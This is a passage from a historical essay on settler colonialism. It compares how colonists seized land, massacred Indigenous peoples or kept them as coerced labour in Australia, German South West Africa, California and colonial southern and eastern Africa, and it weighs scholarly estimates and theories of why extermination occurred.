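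The *Mabo* case came from the Murray Islands, between Queensland and New Guinea. Eddie Mabo and other Meriam people sued Queensland for recognition of their rights to land there, and six of the seven judges agreed with them. The Meriam lived in villages and tended gardens that fathers passed on to their sons. The court could therefore have ruled for them on the ground that they were more "advanced" than Aboriginal people on the mainland, but Brennan refused to rank peoples and rejected the old rule altogether. He held that Britain's power to govern the country, which the court did not question, did not make it the owner of every acre. Native title survived annexation and continued unless a government extinguished it, for example by granting the land to someone else.

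The ruling came too late for most of the land settlers had wanted. Four of the judges held that governments generally owed no damages for native title they had extinguished by granting the land to others, although the Racial Discrimination Act of 1975 limited this rule. Parliament then passed the Native Title Act of 1993, which let Indigenous people throughout the country claim land that governments had not already granted away, according to Founding Docs, an Australian archive of historical documents.

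Sheep farmers might still have driven Aboriginal people off their land if Australian courts had recognized native title long before *Mabo*. The U.S. Supreme Court recognized Native Americans' right to occupy their land in 1823, and the government still removed them. But because Australian law recognized no such right, colonists could take land without paying even a token price, and Aboriginal people had no treaty to take to court.

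### How a dead sheep could lead to a massacre

Sheep and cattle ate the plants that Aboriginal people relied on and crowded people out of waterholes. Aboriginal people killed livestock, for food or to force the settlers to leave, and sometimes killed a shepherd who had abused women or taken over a sacred place. The settlers, many of whom had put their life savings into their animals, then rode out in armed parties to attack the nearest camp. They seldom knew or cared whether the people in it were responsible. Some settlers also left out flour mixed with arsenic or strychnine.

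Researchers at the University of Newcastle in Australia spent years mapping the worst of these attacks. The map's *Introduction* defines a frontier massacre as the deliberate killing of six or more relatively undefended people in one operation, whether by colonists or Aboriginal people. The researchers chose six because hunter-gatherers usually lived in groups of about twenty, and losing six people left the others much less able to find food, raise children or survive another attack.

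The researchers searched more than ninety newspapers, along with police files, diaries and Aboriginal accounts, and rated the quality of the evidence for each site. Where sources gave a range of deaths, the researchers used the lowest number. Their final version, completed in November 2024, lists 438 sites and at least 10,657 deaths between 1788 and 1930. An earlier version had fewer sites but more deaths (11,257), because the researchers later reduced some very high figures that came only from weak evidence recorded long afterward. The totals include 13 massacres of colonists, in which 160 people died, according to the University of Newcastle's *Statistics*, which is slightly older than the final version.

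The researchers divide the massacres into reprisals for a particular incident and "opportunity" massacres, which settlers carried out, for example, to clear an area before bringing in livestock or to keep people away from a waterhole. The two are hard to tell apart because a settler who wanted the land also gained from a reprisal, and he had good reason to tell a magistrate that someone had speared his cattle first.

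Many massacres must be missing from the map. Attackers burned bodies and kept silent, especially after the Myall Creek massacre of 1838, the only one for which colonists were tried and hanged. The map also excludes much of the violence because it counts only attacks that killed at least six people. In Tasmania, for example, sheep farmers spread across the eastern grasslands in the 1820s and fought the Aboriginal people there in what became known as the Black War. The Newcastle researchers count 34 massacres in Tasmania, 29 of them in the 1820s, with 478 Aboriginal victims in total. They count no colonist victims, although Aboriginal fighters killed about two hundred colonists, because the fighters usually attacked isolated huts and killed only a few people at a time. Colonists also killed many Aboriginal people in attacks too small to be counted.

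In 1830 the governor sent more than two thousand soldiers, settlers and convicts across Tasmania in a long line to drive the remaining Aboriginal people onto a peninsula. They captured two. Over the next few years, a government agent persuaded or forced most of the survivors, around two hundred people, to move to Flinders Island, where disease killed most of them.

### The Native Police

In Queensland, the government did much of the killing itself. From 1849 it sent out the Native Mounted Police in groups of six to fifteen Aboriginal troopers under white officers. Researchers who have studied the force for seven years describe it in The Conversation's *Our mapping project shows how extensive frontier violence was in Queensland*. Recruiters usually found troopers far from where they would serve, because these men often saw the local people as strangers or enemies. Some joined because of threats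 or to shorten a prison sentence. Others volunteered, but few had a better way to survive.

A settler who lost cattle could call in the Native Police, who then hunted down Aboriginal people in the area. Officers wrote that they had "dispersed" them, which Queenslanders understood to mean shooting. The historian Jonathan Richards concludes in the Queensland State Archives' *Queensland Frontier Wars* that the force's only purpose was to violently crush Indigenous resistance to settlement. By 1857 the force cost about £16,000 a year, far more than the government spent on blankets or food for Aboriginal people, according to the Harry Gentle Resource Centre's *Mapping and tracking the Native Police in Moreton Bay and nearby districts*.

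Taxpayers paid for this, as they had paid much of the cost of removing the Cherokee. The police force is evidence against McNamee's view that settlers and the state want different things. Government agents took part in about half of the massacres on the Newcastle map. In Queensland after 1859, settlers elected the parliament that paid the police, so settlers and the state wanted much the same things.

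No one counted the victims of the Native Police. Evans and Ørsted–Jensen (2014), in *'I Cannot Say the Numbers that Were Killed'*, estimated their number from data on the force's camps and patrols and from surviving reports of clashes. In outline, their method was

deaths = years of camp operation × patrols per year × clashes per patrol × deaths per clash.

Evans and Ørsted-Jensen estimated that the Native Police killed about 41,000 people between 1859 and 1897. Including killings by settlers, and by police in other years, their total for Queensland from the 1820s to the 1900s was 65,180, according to Triple A's *Raymond Evans and Robert Ørsted-Jensen*. They assumed that a police camp lasted seven years on average. The researchers writing in The Conversation found an average of thirteen years and suggested that the Native Police alone might have killed more than 60,000 people.

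Finnane and Richards (2024), in *Speculating about genocide*, accept that colonists killed large numbers of people but consider these calculations unreliable. They found mistakes in counting and arithmetic, and they argue that the surviving records are not a fair sample. A patrol that shot people was probably more likely to leave a report than one that found nobody. Errors also multiply. If patrols per year, clashes per patrol and deaths per clash are each 20 percent too high, the total is 73 percent too high. Camps that lasted longer did not necessarily cause proportionally more deaths, either. If a camp stayed open until resistance had ended, its last years were probably less violent than its first.

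The 65,180 figure is about twenty times the number of Aboriginal deaths that the Newcastle researchers found in Queensland massacres. It is an estimate of all killings, while theirs is a cautious count of documented large ones. The true number almost certainly lies between the two, but that is a very wide range.

### Why northern cattle stations kept Aboriginal workers

From the 1860s settlers took cattle into the tropical north, where they had no convicts and could attract few white workers. Their cattle stations (ranches) came to depend on the labor of the Aboriginal people whose land they occupied. Wolfe acknowledged this as an exception to his theory. The exception is important because the same colonizers treated people of the same supposed race differently when they needed workers.

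Colonists were setting up stations in the Northern Territory in the 1880s and 1890s. The older Newcastle count includes 45 massacres there in those decades, and colonists carried out most of them. Castle and Hagan (2001), in *The 'freeing' of unfree labour*, write that cattlemen took the land by violence when they thought it necessary, and then employed the survivors. At a royal celebration on Elsey station in 1901, white staff fired their revolvers into the air, and every Aboriginal person there fled into the dark. Wootten (2016), in *Where were the Aborigines?*, suggests that the people who fled expected another massacre.

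The survivors knew where the water was, and they could track cattle through unfenced country. They also wanted to stay on their land, where they had ceremonies to perform. Most station work came in the dry season, so a manager could let people leave in the wet season and save on their food. He fed a whole community in return for the labor of some of its members. A cattleman in the Kimberley, in the northwest, described an unwritten rule that "it was our station but their land."

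Aboriginal workers on the stations got poor food and seldom any money. Northern Territory rules set a wage of five shillings a week, but an employer could pay it in goods, or pay nothing if he supported the worker's relatives. An official who inspected the stations in 1945 reported that only the right to quit distinguished most of these workers from slaves. That right meant little when the nearest town was far away and police brought back people who left. As late as 1966, a manager in the Kimberley followed striking workers with a rifle and made them return.

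The cattlemen had little reason to pay for healthy families as long as they had enough workers. In the mid-1940s, two anthropologists investigated why so few children were being born on stations owned by Vestey, a large British company. They found that many adults saw no point in raising more people for Europeans to use. These communities stayed on their land because the stations needed their labor, but that need gave them no reason to expect a future there.

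Aboriginal workers' prospects improved when they could find work elsewhere. In 1942 the Australian army and air force began building roads and airstrips to defend the north against Japan, and they soon employed more Aboriginal people than the cattle industry did. The military paid them in cash and gave them the same food and shelter as white workers. After the war, many Aboriginal people refused to work without wages, which fits Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model.

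### Equal wages and the end of the station camps

In 1965 a union asked the Commonwealth Arbitration Commission to give Aboriginal cattle workers in the Northern Territory the same minimum wage as white workers. Wootten, one of the cattle owners' lawyers, recalls that his clients admitted the stations could not have developed without Aboriginal labor. But they argued that three-quarters or more of their Aboriginal workers were not worth full pay, and that camps would close if the owners had to pay it. The union called no witnesses, and no one asked an Aboriginal worker to testify.

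The commission ruled in March 1966 that Australia must have one industrial law for everyone. It delayed equal pay until December 1968, partly so that owners could plan for Aboriginal workers' "replacement by white labour if necessary," according to the National Museum of Australia's *North Australian Workers Union test case*. A similar ruling in 1967 covered the Kimberley from the same date. Skyring (2009) reports in *The 1968–69 introduction* that Aboriginal men on stations there had been earning $6 to $20 a week. The new minimum was about $39 to $41, from which employers could deduct $9.41 for food and lodging.

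Many owners kept a few skilled young stockmen and told everyone else to leave. In January 1969, people from Christmas Creek station were walking to Fitzroy Crossing on their holiday when staff from another station ordered them onto trailers and left them across a rising river from the town, without food or shelter for the night. Christmas Creek then told officials that it had permanently discharged them and would call the police if they tried to return. Camps of evicted families grew around Fitzroy Crossing and other towns. Skyring points out that these families, already poor on the stations, were now homeless too.

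Some historians on the right blame the commission for interfering in an arrangement that had suited both sides, according to an article on APO, an Australian policy website. Some on the left blame the delay, which gave companies time to get rid of workers before having to pay them properly. Noel Pearson, an Aboriginal lawyer and leader, considers the commission's decision one of the main causes of the social collapse that followed in many communities.

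Castle and Hagan put more weight on technology. Owners had been investing heavily since about 1959. Victoria River Downs, one of the largest stations, spent about £800,000 on improvements in the four or five years before the hearing. New fences, and yards with water to attract the cattle, made rounding them up so much easier that the stations needed half as much labor. Motorbikes and helicopters reduced the need further. By 1968, 76 percent of the cattle leaving the stations traveled at least part of the way by truck, and hardly any Aboriginal drovers still had work.

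Skyring argues that station owners lost three subsidies within a few years: nearly free labor, cheap land and pension money. The state raised rents on Kimberley leases by 300 percent in 1969. Aboriginal people on stations had become eligible for old-age pensions in 1960, and station owners kept much of what the government sent until investigators began to look into the practice. The article on APO also cites drought and a fall in beef prices in the 1970s.

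Wages and machines were partly connected causes. The heavy investment began around the time the government raised the minimum wage for Aboriginal workers, and a fence is a better investment when the workers it replaces cost more. But an owners' representative told the commission that they wanted to employ as few people of any kind as possible, which suggests many of the jobs would probably have disappeared even without the raise. Equal pay best explains why owners evicted people so suddenly in 1969, while machines better explain why the stations never hired them back in large numbers.

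In the formula, higher wages and new machines both reduced the surplus an owner could get from keeping an Aboriginal community on the station. Once the surplus no longer covered the cost of feeding everyone, the owner removed the community, much as the sheep farmers had done in the south. But he did not send for the Native Police. By then, Aboriginal people could vote and claim unemployment benefits, and many other Australians supported them.

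Some had also left before the owners could evict them. In August 1966 Vincent Lingiari led the Gurindji people off Wave Hill, a Vestey station. Wootten gives their number as eighty, while the National Archives of Australia's *The Wave Hill 'walk-off'* says 200, including families. They first demanded better pay, and soon their land back. In 1975 the prime minister, Gough Whitlam, poured a handful of its soil into Lingiari's hand. A law passed the next year let Aboriginal people in the Northern Territory claim traditional land, and by 1981 they held about 30 percent of the territory. But the law excluded land leased to cattle companies, which included much of the country where they and their parents had worked.

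## Why did extermination happen where native labor was wanted?

Cattlemen in northern Australia killed many Aboriginal people while taking their land, but let the survivors stay as long as the stations needed workers. The need for labor makes two other cases harder to explain. In German South West Africa, now Namibia, an army destroyed most of the Herero people while the colony's governor was asking it to spare them as workers. In California, landowners had relied on Native labor for decades, yet the Native population fell by about four-fifths in the generation after the discovery of gold.

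### A colony planned around African workers

Germany claimed South West Africa in 1884. Officials considered it the only German colony with a climate suitable for permanent European settlement. The Herero, in the center, and the Nama, in the south, lived mainly by herding.

Theodor Leutwein, the first governor, wanted settlers to own most of the land and Africans to work for them. According to Zimmerer's *Planning Frenzy* (2024), the aim was to transfer 75 percent of the land to the government and leave Africans the rest. From 1894, police in one district could assign an employer to people who moved around without work. Leutwein wanted a poll tax to force more Africans to earn wages, but decided in 1903 that it would only drive people away from the white settlements. His officials also drafted a pass law that they were too weak to enforce.

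Traders cheated the Herero, whites killed and raped individual Africans, and settlers took more and more land. On January 12, 1904, the Herero revolted under their paramount chief, Samuel Maharero. Within days they held all of central Namibia except the military posts. They killed 123 Germans but spared women, children and missionaries, as their leaders had ordered. In March, Maharero wrote to Leutwein that the whites had started the war by killing Herero "with guns and in prisons" (*Letter from Samuel Maharero, Paramount Chief of the Herero People*, translation in German History in Documents and Images).

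False rumors that the Herero had murdered and mutilated hundreds of men, women and children led many Germans to call for their annihilation. Leutwein objected in a report to Berlin on February 23. He doubted that anyone could exterminate 60,000 to 70,000 people, and he wanted to keep them as small-scale cattle breeders and especially as laborers. He still meant to make the Herero "politically dead" by breaking up their institutions and confining them to reserves barely large enough to live on. Maamberua, in *Leutwein, Von Trotha and Maharero*, blames him for building the system that made genocide possible. That criticism is fair, but unlike Trotha's plan, Leutwein's required the Herero to stay alive.

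### Trotha's war against the Herero

The authorities in Berlin put Lieutenant General Lothar von Trotha in command. He had fought in East Africa and China but did not know South West Africa. Zimmerer (2024) recounts in *The First Genocide of the Twentieth Century* that Leutwein urged Trotha to negotiate and told him the colony would need Herero labor. Trotha replied that South West Africa was supposed to be a colony of white settlers, who should do the work themselves.

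On August 11 his troops attacked at Ohamakari, near the Waterberg plateau. Many Herero had gathered there with their families and cattle, apparently expecting a peace offer. Most of them broke through the German lines and fled east into the Omaheke, a semi-desert. The Germans pursued them, shot stragglers and occupied the waterholes along its edge, and thousands of Herero died of thirst. Major Ludwig von Estorff, who led one of the pursuing units, proposed that the army take back the survivors, but Trotha refused.

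On October 2 Trotha proclaimed that his troops would shoot any Herero found in German territory, armed or not, and would no longer shelter women and children. He told the soldiers to fire over the heads of women and children so that they would run away, but they could run only into the desert. Two days later he wrote to the General Staff that "the nation as such must be destroyed."

Emperor Wilhelm II revoked the order in December. Zimmerer thinks Berlin feared that other countries would use the order as propaganda, but that military problems mattered more. The army could not watch the whole edge of the desert, typhus and malaria were spreading among the soldiers, and the Nama had gone to war in the south. Alfred von Schlieffen, the chief of the General Staff, supported the change even though he agreed with Trotha's aim, because he thought Trotha lacked the power to achieve it. The chancellor,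 Bernhard von Bülow, warned the emperor of the economic damage, but according to Wikipedia's *Herero and Namaqua genocide*, he had no authority over the army.

### Camps that destroyed their own workforce

The Nama fought as guerrillas. The Germans occupied their waterholes too, and in April 1905 Trotha promised food and work to those who surrendered. The army held captured Herero and Nama in concentration camps and supplied them as laborers to private employers and government projects. Officials hoped the camps would also train prisoners to work for whites after the war.

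The worst camp was on Shark Island, off the port of Lüderitz. About 1,700 Nama arrived there in September 1906, although they had surrendered on the understanding that they could settle in their home district. Almost 500 men began blasting rock for a quay. They had poor food and little protection from the cold, wet weather, and scurvy spread. Soon so few could work that the blasting stopped. Emil Laaf, a missionary in Lüderitz, recorded that as many as 27 people died in one day. He also reported that the regional commander, Berthold von Deimling, had said no Nama would leave the island alive while he was in charge.

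Estorff, by then commander of the colonial troops, moved the camp to the mainland in April 1907, and the death rate quickly fell. His predecessors could have saved many of their workers by doing the same. By the army's own count, 7,682 prisoners died in the camps between October 1904 and March 1907, 30 to 50 percent of everyone it had held. Hans Tecklenburg, the deputy governor, wrote in 1905 that suffering would discourage the Herero from rebelling again for generations, though he conceded that so many deaths were an economic loss.

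Estimates for the end of the nineteenth century put the Herero at 70,000 to 80,000 and the Nama at 15,000 to 20,000, but such figures go back to missionaries' very rough guesses from the 1870s. *Lothar von Trotha's Extermination Order*, from German History in Documents and Images, gives an estimate that the Germans killed 80 percent of the Herero. That would mean 48,000 deaths and 12,000 survivors if there were 60,000 Herero before the war, Leutwein's lower figure, or 64,000 deaths and 16,000 survivors if there were 80,000. About 1,000 of the survivors had escaped to British territory with Maharero. The German government recognized the killings as genocide in 2021.

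After the war, officials went back to Leutwein's plans with much more power to carry them out. The government took nearly all Herero and Nama land in 1906 and 1907. Regulations issued in 1907 required every African over seven to wear a numbered metal token around the neck. Africans could not own cattle or riding animals without permission, so most had to work for whites. The police could punish Africans without visible means of support as vagrants. The rules also banned African settlements of more than ten families, to spread workers evenly among the farms.

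None of this could replace the dead. In 1911 the colony had only 23,227 working African men, and employers needed an estimated 15,000 more workers. Leutwein, whom Berlin had more or less forced out, wrote bitterly that Germany had spent several hundred million marks to destroy the colony's entire cattle economy and two-thirds of its African workforce.

### Native labor in California before the Gold Rush

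Spanish missions in California used forced Native labor, and ranchers continued the practice under Mexican rule. One of the best-documented employers is John Sutter, a Swiss immigrant who founded the settlement of New Helvetia in the Sacramento Valley in 1839. Even in 1847, the valley had fewer than 300 white people and more than 20,000 Native people. *Saved So Much as Possible for Labour* (Hurtado, 1982) describes how Sutter employed up to 600 Native people to harvest his wheat. Some came for trade goods, and about two weeks' work bought a plain muslin shirt. When he was short of workers, his Native soldiers captured others in the foothills and guarded them in a corral at night. He also paid off debts by lending workers to other ranchers.

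Sutter advised an overseer to punish livestock thieves severely but not to wipe out the Native population, because landowners needed its labor. The population declined anyway. Epidemics killed thousands, and Sutter's demand for workers separated families and left villages open to attack while the men were away. An 1846 census counted 85 men and 18 women among his permanent Native workers. Hurtado argues that a shortage of women made it harder for Native communities to recover from their losses.

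After James Marshall discovered gold in 1848, employers at first put Native people to work in the mines. According to the American Social History Project's *Early Accounts of Indians in the California Gold Rush*, reports from 1848 and early 1849 suggest there were about twice as many Native miners as white ones, and most of the Native miners were probably bound to white employers. More than 250,000 aspiring miners arrived in California between 1849 and 1852, according to Macmillan's *Golden California*. That was more than 800 for every white person who had lived in the Sacramento Valley in 1847.

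### How the 1850 Act legalized forced service

In April 1850, California's first legislature passed the Act for the Government and Protection of Indians. Johnston-Dodds (2002), in *Early California Laws and Policies Related to California Indians*, sets out how it supplied white employers with labor:

- A person could get custody of a Native child, and the right to the child's earnings, until a boy turned 18 or a girl turned 15. A justice of the peace only had to be satisfied that no one had used force to obtain the child.
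- Any resident could have a Native person arrested for loitering, begging or "leading an immoral or profligate course of life." Officials could then hire out the "vagrant" to the highest bidder for up to four months.
- A white person could pay a convicted Native person's fine and make him work until he had paid it off.

Native people had little defense against abuse of this law, since no court could convict a white man on their testimony. In 1860 the legislature extended the terms of service. Employers could now keep a boy until he was 25 if he was bound before he turned 14, and could bind adults for ten years. The legislature repealed the section on indentures in 1863, but some employers went on binding people.

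Demand for Native labor was one of the causes of the killing, because the law made it profitable to kidnap Native children. In 1862 a newspaper in Mendocino County, north of San Francisco, reported that kidnappers were selling children for $30 to $150 and that some were said to murder all the adults in a village first. Buyers wanted servants and had no need for the children's parents, who were the people most likely to come looking for them. William Brewer, who traveled through the region for the state geological survey, thought this trade had caused most of the Indian wars in three northern counties. Court records from Eureka, in the same region, give the ages of 110 people whom judges indentured in the early 1860s, and 49 of them were between 7 and 12.

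### Killing, disease and hunger

In *An American Genocide*, Madley writes that California's Native population fell from perhaps 150,000 in 1846 to 30,000 in 1873. According to Newsweek, he estimates that vigilantes, state militiamen and federal soldiers killed 9,000 to 16,000 of them, and probably many more. That range is 8 to 13 percent of the net loss of 120,000 people. In *Indian Survival on the California Frontier*, Hurtado also lists disease, starvation and a falling birth rate as causes.

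Violence made those other causes worse. People hiding from armed parties could not easily gather and store food, and settlers occupied many of the places where those people had found it. Malaria had killed thousands of Native Californians in 1833, long before the Gold Rush, but hunger now made disease deadlier, as it had elsewhere in the Americas. Separating the causes helps show what the killers did directly, but it understates their share of responsibility.

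The state paid for much of the killing. In January 1851 Governor Peter Burnett told the legislature to expect "a war of extermination" to continue until the Indians were extinct. He had already called out the militia twice. Johnston-Dodds found that claims for expeditions against Native people in the 1850s came to $1,293,179. California asked the federal government to repay about $450,000 for the later expeditions and received about half, partly because federal officials considered the militia's pay exorbitant. Blakemore, writing for History.com, reports Madley's higher estimate of about $1.7 million in total state spending.

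These expeditions often met little resistance. On the last day of 1854, a militia of 116 men attacked the Tolowa people near the Oregon border. They killed hundreds and suffered one casualty, according to the USC Shoah Foundation's *Benjamin Madley presents on the genocide of California Indians*. In 1860, respected settlers in Mendocino County openly told a legislative committee that they killed Indians whenever they lost cattle or horses. The committee's majority refused to call this a war, because the victims did not fight back.

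Joseph Lamar, who represented the area, dissented. He defended most of the settlers and proposed distributing Native families among white employers as servants. The legislature extended the indenture law the same year. Its members evidently saw no conflict between paying men to kill Native people and making it easier to keep survivors as servants.

### When white workers cost only a little more

Two letters that Sutter wrote in 1856 show how immigration had made native labor less attractive to an employer (Hurtado, 1988, *Indians in Town and Country*). He sent both to Thomas Henley, the federal superintendent of Indian affairs in California. A year earlier, Sutter had been hiring four to six Nisenan people a week at a dollar a day. He had stopped because, for slightly more, he could get white workers he did not have to watch. The Nisenan no longer accepted payment in clothes and food because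 they could earn cash carrying water and firewood in the nearby town of Marysville.

Settlers had cut down most of the oaks, and they drove Nisenan people away from the rest to keep the acorns for their hogs. They also kept the wild grass for hay, so the Nisenan could not gather its seeds. Acorns and grass seeds had been two of their main foods, and Sutter reported that the Nisenan were now hungry nearly all the time. He feared they would steal from his orchards and vineyards. He asked Henley to send them to a reservation or give him control over two of the communities so he could make them work for food and clothing.

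Henley gave Sutter an official appointment and ordered all the Nisenan in the area to leave. Four communities, 55 to 60 people in all, then begged to stay. They promised to keep away from Marysville and work at "reasonable prices," which meant food and clothing instead of money. Sutter now asked Henley to exempt them, and Henley agreed. Hurtado concludes that the government had turned free laborers into peons. In the coercion model's terms, work in town had given the Nisenan a better outside option, and the threat of removal took it away.

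Their new usefulness did not protect them for long. Sutter nearly lost the farm to his creditors in 1857, and the 1860 census listed only ten Native people in the county, though some may have moved away or been missed. Sutter's letters describe one struggling farm, so they don't show what employers across California thought. But if even Sutter, who was famous for using Native labor, could do without it by 1856, newcomers who had never depended on it had much less reason to want Native people nearby.

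### Four explanations compared

Resistance made the Herero and Nama harder to control, which explains why Germany sent an army. It explains poorly what the army did after Waterberg, when the Herero were no longer a serious military threat. Accepting their surrender would have taken less effort than guarding the edge of a desert, and it would have freed troops to fight the Nama. Schlieffen argued that the Germans could not keep a conquered people in complete subjection for long, so the war had to end in annihilation. He was predicting how hard the Herero would be to control, but three years later German officials were controlling the survivors with passes and police. In California, people too weak to defend themselves were among the easiest to kill.

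The arrival of other workers explains much more about California. It fits the timing, and Sutter gave it as his reason for no longer hiring the Nisenan. Enough demand for servants remained to support a trade in children, but the buyers did not need Native communities to continue existing. No substitute workers arrived in South West Africa. The colony had only about 15,000 white inhabitants by 1915, most of whom wanted African workers. Trotha may have believed that white farmers would do their own work, but Leutwein, who had governed the colony for a decade, had told him otherwise.

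In both German South West Africa and California, many of the people who ordered or carried out the killing lost nothing when workers died. Trotha had no farm to run, and taxpayers in Germany paid for his war. Leutwein was responsible for the colony's economy but could not overrule him. The state paid California's militiamen whether or not ranchers lost their harvesters. This explains why the need for labor did not stop these men, but not why they killed. It also does not explain why some German settlers joined in the early massacres, since settlers as a group depended on African labor.

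The remaining explanations are ideology and revenge. Hull (2005), in *Absolute Destruction*, explains the genocide in South West Africa mainly by the habits of the German army, which increasingly sought the total destruction of its enemies and was under no effective civilian control. Zimmerer objects that this neglects Trotha's belief in a coming "race war." Trotha had rejected the argument about labor before the battle at Waterberg, so the Herero's escape cannot have given him the idea of extermination. Zimmerer is persuasive about what Trotha wanted, but Hull better explains why the army let him pursue it for months. What happened at Shark Island supports both accounts, because officers there let their own workers die after Trotha had left the colony.

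In California, racism made it easier to kill Native people and to treat their disappearance as inevitable, as Burnett did. But Sutter's generation had also considered Native people inferior and wanted them alive, so racism alone does not explain why the killing increased so much after 1848, when the number of newcomers and their demand for land and gold both rose.

California requires a change to the labor theory but does not refute it. Employers there wanted individual workers, especially children, and could profit from them while their communities were being destroyed. South West Africa is a counterexample to the claim that conquerors spare people whose labor they cannot replace. Counting only the interests of the people in command does not rescue the claim, because Trotha had no evident material interest in an empty colony. If his hatred also counted as an interest, the theory would fit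 any outcome. A narrower version survives, in which the need for labor protects people only if those who need it can restrain those with the guns. Leutwein could not restrain Trotha, and the emperor did so only after the army had found that it could not complete the extermination.

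## What happened where settlers depended on African labor?

German South West Africa was an extreme case. Elsewhere in Africa, settlers who relied on African workers generally took their land but kept them alive. Lloyd, Metzer and Sutch (2013), in *Settler Economies in World History*, treat Algeria, Kenya, Southern Rhodesia (now Zimbabwe) and similar places as a separate type of settler colony. Whites there never outnumbered the indigenous population, and they relied on the colonizing country to secure their land and a supply of cheap labor.

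Most Africans did not need to work for settlers because they could live off their own fields and herds. Settlers and colonial governments therefore tried to take away that alternative while keeping people close enough to employ.

### Herders and foragers at the Cape

In 1652 the Dutch East India Company set up a supply station at the Cape of Good Hope. During the eighteenth century, Dutch-speaking stock farmers called trekboers spread from there into the dry interior. *A total extinction confidently hoped for* (Adhikari, 2010) describes how the trekboers made servants of the Khoikhoi, who herded sheep and cattle, and tried to exterminate the San, who hunted and gathered.

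Smallpox killed many Khoikhoi in the southwestern Cape in 1713, and by the 1720s colonists had robbed most Khoikhoi there of their herds. Trekboers wanted the survivors as herdsmen because they knew the country and were skilled with animals. At first farmers paid them in food and livestock and let them keep their own animals. As the Khoikhoi lost other ways to live, farmers cut their pay to bare subsistence, confiscated their stock and kept their children so that the parents would stay. By the end of the century most of these workers were little better off than serfs.

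The trekboers' livestock fouled the San's waterholes, and the trekboers shot the game. San bands raided the herds and killed the herdsmen, many of whom were Khoikhoi. Mounted militias called commandos then tracked down San camps, surrounded them at night and attacked at dawn. They killed nearly all the men and took many of the women and children as laborers. Khoikhoi servants made up most of some commandos. The largest expedition, in 1774, reported killing 503 people and capturing 239, while one settler died. In 1777 the government in Cape Town, which had usually urged restraint, authorized commandos to kill San wherever they found them.

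Adhikari conservatively estimates that colonists killed 300 to 400 San a year from about 1770 to 1798. That is 8,400 to 11,200 people, in a region where perhaps 30,000 San had lived in 1652.

The contrast fits the labor theory, but the two peoples differed in more than their usefulness to colonists. Khoikhoi depended on herds that colonists could seize, while San bands were mobile and could keep fighting from the mountains. Trekboers thought San men were useless as workers and too dangerous to guard. The treatment of San children is better evidence for the theory, because farmers prized them as future herders. From 1775 the government let masters keep these children until they were twenty-five, and many never got free. In 1792 the government offered a reward for captives to reduce the killing, and some colonists began to hunt people for the money.

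Farmers usually called their San captives "Hottentots," the colonial name for Khoikhoi, and many captives came to think of themselves that way. As in California, some children survived the destruction of their society because settlers wanted their labor.

### How governments made African farmers need wages

Captives could provide enough labor for scattered livestock farms, but the mines and plantations of the late nineteenth and twentieth centuries needed many more workers. Governments helped employers get them by taking land from Africans. South Africa's Natives Land Act of 1913 barred Africans in most of the country from buying or renting land outside reserves, which covered about 7 percent of the country. Whites were about a fifth of the population. Many African families had been farming white-owned land in return for a share of the crop, and the act pushed them to become laborers or leave.

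Frankema, Green and Hillbom (2016) point out in *Endogenous Processes of Colonial Settlement* that Europeans in Africa found it much easier to get land than to make people who had another livelihood work on it. The Europeans often took more land to get workers.

Taxes on huts or on adult men meant that a family could no longer live entirely on what it grew, but it could earn the cash by selling crops instead of taking a job. *Labour Supplies in Historical Perspective* (Arrighi, 1970) cites a 1903 estimate by observers in Southern Rhodesia that earning cash from wages took about three times as much effort as earning it from produce. A tax would therefore send someone to the mines only if the family had no spare land, could not reach a market or was not allowed to grow what buyers wanted. Nyasaland (now Malawi) encouraged estate work more directly. From 1901 to 1921 it taxed Africans who worked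 on European estates at 3 shillings and everyone else at 6.

Passes made it harder for workers to leave a bad employer. Kenya's pass, the kipande, recorded a man's employment history. The government introduced it in a 1915 law, was enforcing it by 1919 and abolished it in 1947, according to SourceWatch's *Colonialism in Kenya*. By 1920 every African man who left his reserve had to have one. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, a pass like this lowers the worker's outside option, meaning what he could expect if he left, because he can no longer easily look for a better job.

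Governments also limited what Africans could grow. Kenya's settlers were few but politically powerful, and they secured an almost complete ban on African coffee growing. The ban protected settlers from African competition and removed one of the best ways for Africans to earn cash without taking a job.

Some Kenyans found more land by becoming squatters on settlers' farms. In Kenya, squatters were families who grew food and grazed animals on a farm with the owner's permission, in return for work. A 1918 ordinance required them to work for the owner at least 180 days a year. This arrangement let settlers with more land than money get workers for little cash.

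Employers could hold wages down further by agreeing not to compete for workers. South Africa's gold-mining companies recruited most of their African miners through joint organizations, so one mine could not easily attract another's workers with higher pay. The men came on contracts of several months, usually leaving their families in the reserves, where they grew part of their food. The mines could therefore pay less than a family needed to live, much as the mines at Potosí had depended on food from Andean villages. The companies benefited when reserves had enough land for families to grow some of their food but too little for them to live without wages.

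### Where Southern Rhodesia's wage workers came from

The British South Africa Company occupied Southern Rhodesia in the 1890s, hoping to find gold. In the early years, officials and African police often rounded men up for the mines. Africans called this chibaro, a word for forced labor or slavery, and later used the same word for the contract labor that recruiters supplied.

The economist William Barber gave a gentler explanation of how a wage labor force developed in Rhodesia. He built on W. Arthur Lewis's theory that a poor farming sector has more workers than it needs. Employers can keep hiring these workers at a wage perhaps 30 to 50 percent above what they lived on at home, and wages rise only when the spare labor runs out. Barber thought women did most of the routine farm work, so half the men could leave for a year without reducing the harvest. Until the mid-1940s, no more than 45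 percent of local able-bodied men were in wage work. Real wages began to rise around 1950, after the share had reached half, as Barber's account predicted.

Arrighi objected that the country started with a shortage of labor, not a surplus. Employers could not find enough workers in 1896–1903, 1905–11 and 1916–19. African men also did more farm work than Barber assumed, especially at planting and harvest. Nor had Africans been slow to respond to markets. Before 1904 they grew most of the food the mines bought, and in 1903 they earned about £350,000 from selling grain, livestock and other produce. They stayed out of the mines because farming paid better for the effort.

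Wages are the strongest evidence for this argument. They rose markedly between 1896 and 1903, as expected in a labor shortage. Then a speculative boom in Rhodesian mining shares collapsed in London, and companies that had cared little about costs had to make a profit from gold. Employers organized to hold wages at what a single man needed to live, plus a little for his family's most urgent cash expenses. By 1922, real wages were lower than in 1904, even though labor had been scarce for most of the previous fifteen years and a free labor market should have raised them.

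At that wage, employers needed political measures to bring in enough workers. The government had decided in 1897 to create reserves, and in 1909 it began charging rent to Africans who lived outside them. More people moved into the reserves, and by 1941 officials considered 62 of the 98 reserves overpopulated. African farm sales per person fell, while real wages hardly changed until the end of the Second World War. As African farms became less productive relative to the settler economy, more men had to look for jobs. Arrighi accepts that Lewis's theory fit Rhodesia for about two decades after this, but only because government policy had created the surplus of workers that the theory assumes.

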